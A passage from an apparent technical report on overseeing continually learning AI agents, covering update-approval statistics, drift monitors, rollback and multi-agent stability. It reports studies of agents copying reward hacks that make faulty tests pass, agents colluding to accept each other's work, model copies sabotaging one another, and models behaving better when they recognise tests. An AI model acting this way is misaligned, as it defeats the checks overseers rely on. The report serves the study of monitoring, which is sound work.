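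A stable model need not be the best one. In another of their examples, the model predicts the flip of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With a natural bias *μ* of 0.2 and an influence *ε* of 0.2, retraining settles at *μ*/(1 − *ε*) = 0.25, while the loss is lowest at *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*) = 0.33. The difference in loss is slight here, and they prove that under their conditions the two points lie close together when influence is weak. But "best" means only the lowest loss, and the provider chose how to measure loss. A service agent that hands out refunds may attract customers who ask for refunds, and retraining on those customers may produce the same agent each week. A flat score over several months is evidence that the agent and its surroundings have stopped changing, but they may have settled into a harmful state.

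The theorem is more useful for thinking about agents than for certifying them. Language models do not have losses of the required shape, and Perdomo and colleagues show that convergence can fail if any one of their conditions does. Later work relaxes these conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that learning methods reach stability, however the data respond, if their average loss per round approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The stable result is a mixture of models, from which the provider would pick one at random. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) seeks such mixtures with few deployments when losses are convex, even where a tiny change in the model changes the data abruptly. The original framework, however, assumes that the same model always produces the same data. A wholesaler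 whose own agent learns violates this assumption.

### A hundred small losses

Suppose the provider does retest, and accepts any update that is at most 0.1 percentage points worse than the version in use. Some tolerance is unavoidable, because no finite test can show that two versions are exactly equal. But after a hundred accepted updates, the agent may be ten percentage points worse than it was at the start.

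In drug trials, a new medicine may only have to be "not much worse" than the last one approved, so quality can decline over a series of approvals. Statisticians call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for software that diagnoses patients. Each version was scored on sensitivity (the share of sick people it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). An update passed if a statistical test indicated that it was at most five percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

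Several approval policies were compared in simulations. A rolling baseline compares each update with the version in use, and a fixed baseline compares it with the first version. A stricter policy compares it with every version approved so far and divides a limited chance of error among the tests. In one simulation, the manufacturer's proposals gradually deteriorated. Each was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures swapped roles each time. In another, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity of the final version.

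| Policy | Gradual decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Rolling baseline | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Fixed baseline | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |

With the rolling baseline, about nine updates passed in the gradual decline, and the software lost seven points. The fixed baseline prevented that, but once the software had improved well beyond the first version, an update could undo most of the improvement and still pass. To prevent both losses, a provider has to compare each update with the first version and with the best version since.

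The strict policy is slow, however, so patients would wait longer for improvements. When every proposal was a large improvement, its average sensitivity over the whole run was 0.753, against 0.771 for the rolling baseline and 0.790 for accepting everything. Feng and colleagues concede that the policy cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating, and they suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years.

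Their guarantees assume that the patient population stays the same. In their simulation of trends that made bad updates look good at certain times, the strict policy averaged 0.687 over the run, compared with 0.712 for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that, in general, such procedures control the error rate only if the data come independently from one unchanging distribution. An agent that changes its own data violates this assumption in normal operation.

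A fixed baseline also makes bio-creep easier to detect. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of its tasks and the provider uses a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.1 percentage points, the provider needs about 1.1 million tasks for each version. Detecting a drop of ten points takes about 155 tasks for each version. If each update lowers the success rate by 0.1 points, the decline is very hard to detect between successive versions but easy to detect between the first version and the hundredth, provided that someone has kept the first version.

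A score can also stay level while the agent's behaviour changes. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for routing requests safely, recommends also measuring the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, refusing, or authorising an action. If an update corrects 3% of decisions and spoils another 3%, the success rate stays the same, but this measure is 6%. Some changes may be improvements, so the measure only identifies requests to review. It also misses answers that become wrong, because the type of outcome has not changed. *RADE* proposes testing every update on a permanent set of tasks and a fresh set, which is the minimum for an agent that learns. The permanent set allows comparison over years, and the fresh set somewhat resembles current work.

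### Eighty-eight false alarms a year

Frequent testing produces frequent false alarms. A provider on Cursor's five-hour schedule could release 1,752 updates a year. If it tests each one at the usual 5% significance level, it can expect about 88 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. The chance of at least one false alarm exceeds 50% after fourteen updates, or less than three days. Engineers will soon stop investigating alarms if a false one occurs about every four days.

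Dividing the 5% among all the tests leaves 0.003% for each. This makes false alarms rare, but the provider then needs nearly four times as many test tasks to detect the same change. It also wastes information, because each test leaves out the earlier results. Ten slightly bad results in a row are strong evidence of a decline, but none of them would trigger an alarm on its own.

Sequential methods accumulate evidence across tests. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the task as detecting a change point, the unknown moment when scores begin to follow a different distribution. The provider wants an alarm soon after that moment and rarely before it.

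Factories have used one such method, the cumulative-sum chart, since the 1950s. Suppose an agent faces 200 test tasks a day and normally fails 5% of them, or ten. The provider keeps a running total *S*, adds each day's failures *x* in excess of twelve, and never lets the total fall below zero:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 12), with an alarm when *S* reaches 10

On four ordinary days with 9, 12, 10 and 11 failures, *S* stays at zero. Then the true failure rate rises to 7%, and the next five days have 14, 13, 15, 14 and 15 failures. *S* rises to 2, 3, 6, 8 and 11, which triggers the alarm on the fifth day. A separate 5% test on each day would have raised no alarm, because it needs 16 failures in a day. If the failure rate did not change, this chart would raise a false alarm roughly every 200 days, while the daily tests would raise about sixteen a year.

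The chart has to be tuned in advance and is certain to give a false alarm if it runs long enough. An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever giving one. It works like a bet against the claim that the agent is healthy. Suppose the provider accepts a failure rate of up to 5% and worries about 10%. The test starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 2 (10/5) whenever the agent fails a task and by 0.947 (90/95) whenever the agent succeeds. If the true failure rate is 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the bet is fair, and at a lower rate it loses money on average.

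Statisticians call the stake an e-process. By Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, a stake that starts at 1, never goes negative and does not grow on average has at most a probability *α* of ever reaching 1/*α*. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off while the agent is healthy, even if the provider checks the stake after every task and stops whenever it likes. If the agent fails ten of its first 100 tasks, the stake is then about 7.9. If it fails five of the next 50, the stake rises to about 22 and the alarm goes off.

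The guarantee makes detection slower after a long period of normal performance. After 1,000 tasks at the normal 5% failure rate, the stake has shrunk to less than a ten-millionth of its starting value, and a rise to 10% then takes about 950 tasks to detect instead of 150. Practical versions reduce the delay by adjusting the size of each bet to past results, or by starting new bets at intervals and dividing the false-alarm allowance among them.

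### Monitors for language models

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tried what it calls the industry's default, a 5% test on a rolling window, repeated at every new observation. The test raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. A detector closely related to the cumulative-sum chart stayed within its false-alarm limit but caught a real change only 8% of the time. The change was small, and a chart tuned to raise few false alarms will miss small changes.

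Li's main concern is that the grader may change too. Providers often use another language model to judge their product's answers, and the judge's owner may update it without notice. A falling score could then mean a worse product or a harsher judge. Li's monitor therefore mixes in a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. The product cannot affect those answers, so if the judge grades them differently than before, the judge has changed. One e-process tracks the product's scores, and another tracks the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades.

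In tests with two real changes of judge, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs when a newer model silently replaced the old one, and in 110 of 120 runs when the judge received stricter instructions. In a second set of tests, on summaries, it was correct in all 240 runs with stricter instructions. The tests used existing datasets, and at least some of the declines in the product were artificial, so performance on a live agent is unknown. If both alarms sound close together, the monitor is designed to attribute the change to the judge, so it would temporarily miss a real decline in the product at around the same time.

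Kaplan addresses an earlier step, measuring how much of an apparent change is noise. Kaplan first compares two samples from the same unchanged model, so any difference between them is noise, and then induces drift by training two small open models on medical advice that includes a known share of subtly harmful advice. The instrument reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. The changes were concentrated in certain traits, such as self-interest, so a single overall score would have missed them.

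One of the two models reasons in writing before it answers, and its answers showed no drift until the harmful share of its training data reached 90%. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model drifted steadily as the harmful share rose. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so the reasoning setting is part of the agent state, and testing with one setting does not cover the other. Kaplan studied chat answers from two models with eight or nine billion weights, which leaves open whether reasoning also masks drift in larger agents.

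The most ambitious and least tested design is CENTRY (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a model that watches an AI system from outside, predicts its next action, and measures surprise as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the action the system took. It then estimates whether the risk lies in the system's data, hardware or model, and intervenes. In the paper's worked example, an assistant tells a clinician that two medicines need no special monitoring when taken together. CENTRY had given such a confident, unsourced answer a probability of 0.04, so the surprise is 3.22, above the threshold of 2.50. CENTRY then estimates a 0.977 probability that the data risk is raised, and requires the assistant to find two approved sources that agree before answering confidently.

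Banerjee and Raju state that the numbers in this example are invented, and they have not yet tested CENTRY in an experiment. They prove limits on its false alarms and on its delay in detecting a lasting shift. The proof about delay assumes that risk follows a simple linear process with normally distributed noise, and that the size of the shift is known from the moment it occurs, which is seldom true for a provider. CENTRY also works as a kind of rolling baseline, continually updating what counts as normal, so it might never detect a slow enough decline. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that it does not explicitly model risks that arise between several AI systems, and they suggest how to add them.

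### What the statistics take for granted

All these methods depend on knowing whether the agent did a task well. Rao and colleagues report that correct answers for live work often come late, cost a lot or never arrive, and that practitioners lack agreed baselines and thresholds for action. For the purchasing agent, the correct answer would be the price that a competent buyer could have got that morning, which nobody recorded. Some harms take months to appear. By the time the provider learns that an order in March was a mistake, the agent has changed, and that knowledge helps to judge the present agent only if it still resembles the one that placed the order.

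Information from tests can also leak into learning. If a developer tries twenty updates, each with a true success rate of 90%, on the same 400 tasks and keeps the one with the best score, chance alone will make that update look almost three percentage points better than it is. This is one reason Feng and colleagues test an update only on data collected after the developer has proposed it. The leak is more direct for an agent with a memory, because the agent may take notes during the test. The provider should run the test on a copy of the agent and delete the copy afterwards.

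A model that recognises tests is a problem for every method here, because it may behave better under test than with customers. A constant bias would cancel out when the provider compares two versions, but if each version recognises tests more reliably than the last, scores may improve while conduct towards customers does not. Kaplan looked for this effect and found that the most test-like questions drifted as much as the others, but could not rule the effect out. Kaplan also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Recorded customer tasks make more realistic tests, but once the agent does something the original agent did not, the recording cannot show how the wholesaler would have replied.

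The hardest case is memory that differs from customer to customer, because there is no single version to test. If a provider tests each of 500 agents daily at the 5% level, it can expect about 25 false alarms a day. If it pools the results instead, a severe failure at one hospital barely changes the average. When one agent's success rate falls from 90% to 40%, the average of all 500 drops by 0.1 points, which takes about a million tasks to detect. Li found the same problem on a smaller scale. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in one of them, while a monitor that tracked each topic separately did. A provider could track each customer's agent with its own e-process, though a small customer may not generate enough tasks to reach a conclusion. It could also test how the agent learns by running many copies through different simulated histories and examining the range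 of agents that result. This would give some evidence about agents it has not yet seen. But in Shao and colleagues' simulation, a single well-rated refund was enough to change an agent's behaviour, so the provider would need many varied histories.

### Staged release and rollback

Software companies have long handled constant change by releasing a new version to 1% of users, watching the results, and then either extending the release or restoring the old version. This solves part of the problem. Because both versions work in the same week, a price rise or a new kind of request affects both, and the difference between their results isolates the effect of the update. This difference measures the left-hand bracket in the equation at the start of this section on real work. Starting with a few users also limits the damage while the provider is still unsure about the update.

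Staged releases take time, though. If an agent handles 100,000 tasks a day and 1% of them go to the new version, detecting a fall in success from 90% to 89% takes almost six days. On a five-hour schedule, more than 25 further updates would be waiting by then. A provider that updates every few hours will therefore struggle to collect enough data from each staged release to detect small losses. A sequence of staged releases is also a rolling baseline, so bio-creep can go undetected unless some users stay on a much older version for comparison. The method also can't check changes that happen without a release, such as when an agent writes itself a note.

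Rollback works best for weights, because a provider that saved a checkpoint can restore it exactly. The provider still needs a reliable alarm, and Li points out that a false one may lead a team to roll back a product that is working properly. Deciding whether to roll back memory is harder. If an agent picked up a bad habit on day 40 and the provider notices on day 60, restoring the memory from day 39 also deletes three weeks of delivery instructions and agreed prices that the hospital needs.

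A provider also cannot roll back the agent's surroundings. Orders stay placed and e-mails stay sent. If a wholesaler's agent has learned that the hospital pays €4.60, the wholesaler still has that information after the hospital's provider restores the old agent. The restored agent then fails at the rate *R*(*s*₀, *D*ₜ), which the provider has to measure anew because the original approval covered only *R*(*s*₀, *D*₀). The model of Perdomo and colleagues does not capture this, because it assumes that the data depend only on the system now in use, so restoring the old system restores the old data.

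## Harm that appears only when systems work together

The price of gloves could rise even if neither the hospital's agent nor the wholesaler's had changed since release. Each might act exactly as it did in its own tests, and the harm would come from their interaction. The clearest evidence of the effects of interaction comes from experiments in which every agent's weights stay fixed, because retraining then cannot explain the result. In these experiments, the agents still read one another's messages and files, and some keep a memory.

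*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a proof that the safety of a group does not follow from the safety of its members. Suppose a regulator wants a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both agents are on it. Agent A1 reads confidential files, and agent A2 reads only public ones. Agent B1 posts whatever it receives on a website, and agent B2 sends it only to authorised staff. A1 is safe with B2, and A2 is safe with B1, so all four must be on the list. But the list then approves A1 with B1, a pair that publishes confidential files. The regulator could leave A1 off the list, but that would also forbid its safe combination with B2.

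An older experiment found such a combination in real models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) reported that two models produced vulnerable code in 43% of cases when used together, but in under 3% when used separately. A person seeking the harmful result had divided the work between the models, so Nugteren's policy brief, *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, goes too far in presenting this as a failure that came "solely from interaction". The experiment shows that combining models can be dangerous, but not that agents would do the same on their own.

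### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways a group of agents can fail, based on the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways to reach it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for an ambulance, as American drivers do, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. Either rule works if everyone follows it. With both conventions in use, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without the extra training failed in two. The training itself might have made the models worse at driving, so a pair trained on the same convention would have been a better comparison.

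Conflict, in the broad sense, occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They had no way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Frequent requests from one agent do little damage, so a test of a single agent could easily have missed the problem.

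Anthropic also told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Each instruction was harmless by itself, but the copies soon treated one another as deliberately obstructive and began to sabotage one another's work and lock one another out. Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each of several models. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one copy had shut out the rest. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. A manager who had seen all three instructions could have prevented the conflict, but nobody sees all the instructions when the agents belong to three different companies.

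Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. The standard example is sellers cooperating to keep prices high, but collusion can also undermine safety checks. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that check each other's work on computer code. A rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log, but the logs ran to at least 2,000 characters and messages could hold only 200, so agents could comply only by rejecting the work. A reward usually favoured accepting, and in earlier research that Cahyono cites, pairs of agents came to accept each other's work anyway in 94% of runs across ten models.

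Cahyono took 45 pairs of agents that had already begun to collude, from three model families, and changed one condition at a time. When the agents learned that the reward had ended, they still accepted each other's work in 56%, 97% or 100% of episodes, depending on the model. Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion. Replacing one agent with a fresh agent of a different model did not end it as long as the reward continued. In 69 of 90 runs, the new pair was colluding within five episodes. Because the habit was stored in memory, replacing one agent left it intact in the other.

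"Collusion" may be too harsh a word, since the agents were working around a rule nobody could obey. When Cahyono let complete logs through, agents that had colluded accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. In this case, repairing the procedure was more reliable than penalising the agents.

### How a cheat spreads through a team

Cahyono's agents were rewarded for bending the rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, examined whether seeing another agent cheat is enough to make an agent cheat. Vaid ran 17 experiments and preregistered the design and predictions of each. They involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked.

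Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, including a faulty one that a correct program would fail. The instructions prohibited code that merely fitted a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a file that listed their teammates' earlier submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest submissions.

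Teammates account for only part of the jump from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Vaid measured the effect of teammates more fairly in an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated.

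| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Vaid found signs that agents may copy an accepted cheat both because they take acceptance as permission and because the cheat shows them what to do. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the agents responded to approval. But most agents copied a cheat even when the automatic check had rejected it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the shared file still cheated. A rejected cheat still contains code that passes a test no honest program can pass. Deleting it from the file might work better than labelling it, but Vaid did not test this.

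Agents sometimes cheated even when no teammate had. After seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, while none did when the file was empty. A monitor that looked for a misbehaving teammate would have found none in that experiment.

Warnings helped if they came early. In one experiment, the file showed one cheater among six teammates, with no labels. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one honest agent named the faulty test in the team chat, and to 2 after two warnings. A single warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat: 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. A note from an honest agent in the file itself made almost no difference.

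Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried a label. On the first of two problems, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents without one.

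On the second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule. Nothing in the design explains why the cheat spread on one problem and not the other, and two problems are too few to estimate how often a cheat would spread. The model also mattered, as Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one.

The habit also carried over less than the headline figures suggest. Among agents that moved on to a second problem in the same session, the cheating rate was 70% for those that had met an accepted cheat on the first problem and 32% for those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, however, notes did carry bad habits into new sessions, so what an agent writes down may determine whether a habit spreads. Each of Vaid's tasks was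 a program with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The experiments show that exposure causes copying in this setting, but they did not measure how often agents that negotiate, schedule or buy would copy cheats.

### Different models copy different cheats

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) makes it look harder for a provider to choose a model that resists other models' bad influence than Vaid's results might suggest. Hu and colleagues trained two small open models until the models learned to fool the program that graded their code. They then showed examples of the two models' work to fourteen other models, whose weights stayed fixed.

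Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the worst of these models. After ten examples from one of the cheating models, it cheated in 84.9% of its submissions, compared with 76.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, OpenAI's models copied and Claude refused. The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other, because they tested different versions. In the same test by Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 17.4% of submissions, far less often than Opus 4.7.

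The type of cheat also made a large difference. Examples from the other small model, which used a cruder trick, led Claude Opus 4.7 to cheat only 18.6% of the time. Hu and colleagues suggest that models adopted the first trick more readily because it sits in a file that looks like part of an ordinary test setup. GPT-5.5's good record also depended on the procedure. When its first attempt failed and the grader returned an error message, it then cheated 24.9% of the time. A single score for how easily a model picks up bad habits would not show these differences.

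Hu and colleagues also derive when a cheat will spread along a chain of agents, each of which learns from the accepted work of the one before. Let *x* be the share of cheats in the accepted work, and let each agent see *k* examples. An agent that sees exactly one cheat among them cheats successfully with probability *θ*. An agent that sees none solves the task honestly with probability *u*. If *x* is small, a share of about *kx* of the agents see one cheat, so about *kxθ* of all attempts become accepted cheats, against about *u* that become accepted honest solutions. The share of cheats at the next step is therefore roughly

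*x*′ = (*kθ*/*u*) *x*

and the cheat spreads if *kθ*/*u* is above one. Suppose agents see five examples and *θ* is 6%. On easy tasks, where they solve 60% honestly, the factor is 0.5 and the cheat dies out. On hard tasks, where they solve 20%, it is 1.5 and the cheat grows, although the agents and their willingness to cheat are the same. In one such chain on hard tasks, cheating among copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro increased after the original cheater had left, and the code acquired more persuasive justifications for the trick along the way.

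Reviewing agents reduced the number of cheats that got through, but they also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of them let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed its tests.

### Shared mistakes and majority opinion

Agents can also pass on unintentional errors, though they do not always make them worse. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) mixed models from three developers (GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B) in chains where each agent revised the previous agent's answer. Over chains of three agents, a score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, with small losses in consistency and quality. An agent from another company can therefore correct an agent's errors as well as add to them.

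Discussion among equals went less well in Anthropic's tests. Groups of four copies of a model had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and facts that only one of them knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes related failures in simulated teams, where agents gave up plans that met the required standards once an agent with apparent authority preferred something else.

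De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this pull towards the majority. They repeatedly told an agent which of two opinions every other agent in its group held, and asked for its own. For nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion nearly always followed the same curve:

*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

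Here *m* is the group's balance of opinion, which ranges from −1 if all the others hold the second opinion to 1 if they all hold the first. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, *β* is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the model's own leaning.

When *β* = 1.5 and each agent leans slightly towards the first opinion (*h* = 0.1), an agent in an evenly divided group chooses that opinion 57% of the time, and the group drifts towards it. But if 88% of the group start with the second opinion, each agent chooses the first only 12% of the time, and the group stays where it is, against the leaning of every member. With a stronger leaning of *h* = 0.2, the group moves to the first opinion even from that start. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that groups of the model Gemma 3 27B could get stuck on the opinion the model leans against for more than 60% of the opinion pairs. For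 other pairs, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels, the groups always returned to the opinion that the model favoured.

Each of these groups consisted of copies of one model. Mixed groups might be harder to trap because their members have different tendencies, or one conformist model might sway the rest. Cahyono, Hu and colleagues and *Hallucination Cascade* did mix models from different developers, but in each study a single team ran all the agents. In real use, each company would also give its agent private instructions and its own memory.

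### What testing in groups can find before release

A provider can look for many of these failures without the real systems its agent would interact with. In several of Vaid's experiments, the "teammates" were only a file that Vaid had prepared. De Marzo and colleagues' curve describes how one agent responds to a reported majority, and a provider could measure it with invented majorities. It could also estimate *θ* and *u* by planting a cheat among an agent's examples. Ordinary tests miss these tendencies largely because they leave out other agents' work, which takes little effort to add.

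Other failures appear only when several live agents interact, but those agents can all come from the same company. Anthropic produced the flooded queue and the sabotage with its own models, and any provider could run copies of its agent against one another before release. *Colosseum* (2026) proposes such audits to detect collusion in groups of agents that are supposed to cooperate. Nugteren accepts that no provider can test its agent with every possible partner, and instead recommends testing it in scenarios with competitive pressure, conflicting instructions and counterparts that pursue different goals.

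Passing a group test is weaker evidence than failing one. If Vaid had given the networks only the second problem, 3,055 agents would have obeyed the rule and the report would have been reassuring. A test of GPT-5.5 that stopped after the first attempt would have missed most of the model's cheating. Group tests should include hard tasks, several rounds and honest failure, because cheating spread under these conditions.

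As more systems interact, finding rare failures soon takes too many trials to be practical. Suppose 200 purchasing and sales agents are on the market, and a harm occurs in one of every 10,000 dealings between a particular pair. As with rare side effects of drugs, a provider needs about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing one case. Testing its agent with all 199 possible counterparts takes about six million trials, which a large company might manage if the tasks are short. If the harm requires two particular counterparts at once, the provider must test 19,701 combinations, which takes about 590 million trials.

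However much it spends, the hospital's provider cannot test against an agent that another company will release next spring, or against the instructions that a wholesaler keeps secret. If the wholesaler's agent raises its price for any buyer that answers within a minute, for example, tests with a simulated seller that lacks this rule will not reveal the problem. Nugteren suggests shared test environments in which several providers can bring their agents together. These could expose clashes between the agents' current versions, as a trial with both drivers would have exposed the clash over ambulances. But the results would apply only to the versions tested, and the wholesaler's agent may bargain differently after a few months of dealing with the hospital's.

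## When learning systems adapt to one another

By then the hospital's agent would have changed too, partly because of how the wholesaler's agent had treated it. The update rule of Shao and colleagues describes a single learner. For two agents that deal with each other, it becomes a pair of rules:

*a*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*a*ₜ, *τ*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

*b*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*b*ₜ, *τ*ₜ, *q*ₜ)

Here *a* and *b* are the states of the hospital's and the wholesaler's agents, *τ* is the record of their latest deal, and *r* and *q* are the feedback that the hospital's and the wholesaler's agents receive, respectively. Both rules contain *τ*, and both agents affect how a deal goes, so each agent's next state depends on the other's current state.

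If the wholesaler's agent never changed, the hospital's agent could eventually learn how to deal with it. When both agents learn, what each has learned describes an earlier version of the other, which has since changed, possibly in response. For example, if the hospital's agent notes that the wholesaler usually concedes at the second offer and acts on that note, the wholesaler's agent may adapt and stop conceding at that point.

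### When joint retraining settles

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extended the theory of systems that change their own training data to several learners at once. Their examples include universities whose applicants tailor their applications to several admission rules, and ride-hailing platforms whose passengers compare prices. With two learners, whose models have the parameters *θ* and *φ*, each round of retraining computes

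*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimises the first learner's average loss on data drawn from *D*(*θ*ₜ, *φ*ₜ)

*φ*ₜ₊₁ = the *φ* that minimises the second learner's average loss on data drawn from *E*(*θ*ₜ, *φ*ₜ)

so each learner fits its model to data that both previous models helped to produce.

For a single learner, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if the factor *εβ*/*γ* is below one. With several learners, each has its own factor, which measures how strongly its data respond to changes in any of the models. Narang and colleagues proved that joint retraining settles if the squares of these factors add up to less than one. If the factors are equal, two learners each need one below 0.71 and ten each need one below 0.32, so the guarantee becomes harder to obtain as the number of learners grows.

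Suppose the hospital's agent bases its offers on a prediction of the wholesaler's prices, while the wholesaler's agent bases its prices on a prediction of the hospital's offers. Both retrain every night. For every 10-cent rise in its prediction, the hospital's agent raises its offers by 8 cents and the wholesaler's agent raises its prices by 15 cents. If the hospital's prediction starts out 10 cents too high, its offers rise by 8 cents, and after one night the wholesaler's prediction is 8 cents too high. The wholesaler's prices then rise by 12 cents, and after the second night the hospital's prediction is 12 cents too high, so the error grows by a fifth every two nights.

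A test against a frozen counterpart would not reveal this. A frozen wholesaler's prices do not respond to the hospital's offers, so the hospital's agent would predict them correctly after one night. The wholesaler's agent would do the same against a frozen hospital. If the hospital raised its offers by only 4 cents for every 10, the error would shrink to 6 cents after two nights and eventually vanish, even though the wholesaler's agent had not changed. If each agent passed on the full 10 cents, they would never settle. An agent that predicts €4.00 and one that predicts €4.60 would swap predictions every night.

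The error grows when the product of the two responses is above one (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2) and shrinks when it is below one (1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6). Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) generalise this to any number of learners in *The Reflexivity Threshold*. They use a matrix in which each entry is an upper bound on how far one learner's retrained model can move per unit of movement in another's. Joint retraining converges to a single stable combination of models if the matrix's spectral radius, its long-run rate of amplification per round, is below one. For two learners that affect only each other, the spectral radius is the square root of the product. The condition of Narang and colleagues is stricter and would not guarantee convergence even when the error shrinks, because 1.5² alone exceeds one.

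A spectral radius above one does not prove that a system is unstable. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct systems above this threshold in which learners keep making losses for a long time, whatever method they use, but other systems above it may be harmless. The spectral radius is also hard to estimate, because each entry in the matrix requires answering a what-if question about another company's model. An outside event such as a rubber shortage can also change both models at once, making it look as if one influenced the other.

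One of their results is easier to use. A provider can weaken its own agent's responses by penalising it for moving away from a reference model. If the hospital's provider cut the response from 15 cents to 10, the product of the two agents' responses would fall from 1.2 to 0.8 and the error would die out, even if the wholesaler changed nothing. The penalty usually also changes where the agents settle.

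Adding learners can make a stable system chaotic. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) proves this for a simple case in which all learners predict the same outcome and adjust their models by a small step each round, while the outcome moves against the predictions. If the steps are small enough, the learners converge to the best joint prediction. But for any fixed step size, the system becomes chaotic once the learners' combined influence is large enough, so that tiny differences at the start lead to very different histories. In one simulation, a combined influence of 14 produced chaos, while the paper's formula implies that the same learners would settle at anything below about 8.5. If each learner has an influence of 1, eight would settle, but fourteen would together overcorrect the error they all respond to, even though each learner's influence and step size are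 unchanged.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* guarantees that a random draw from past models is stable. This guarantee extends to any number of learners, but only if they draw jointly. The hospital and the wholesaler would both have to load the versions they were using on the same randomly chosen past day, which competing or bargaining companies are unlikely to arrange. Meanwhile, the versions in use may still be cycling rather than converging.

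### Why two sellers might keep prices high

Learning systems can also settle on an outcome that harms the people who deal with them. Pricing is the best-studied example. Suppose two wholesalers sell gloves every week. Each earns 10 if both charge a high price and 5 if both charge a low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 12 and the other earns 2. In any single week, the low price earns more whatever the rival does, so both charge it and each earns 5.

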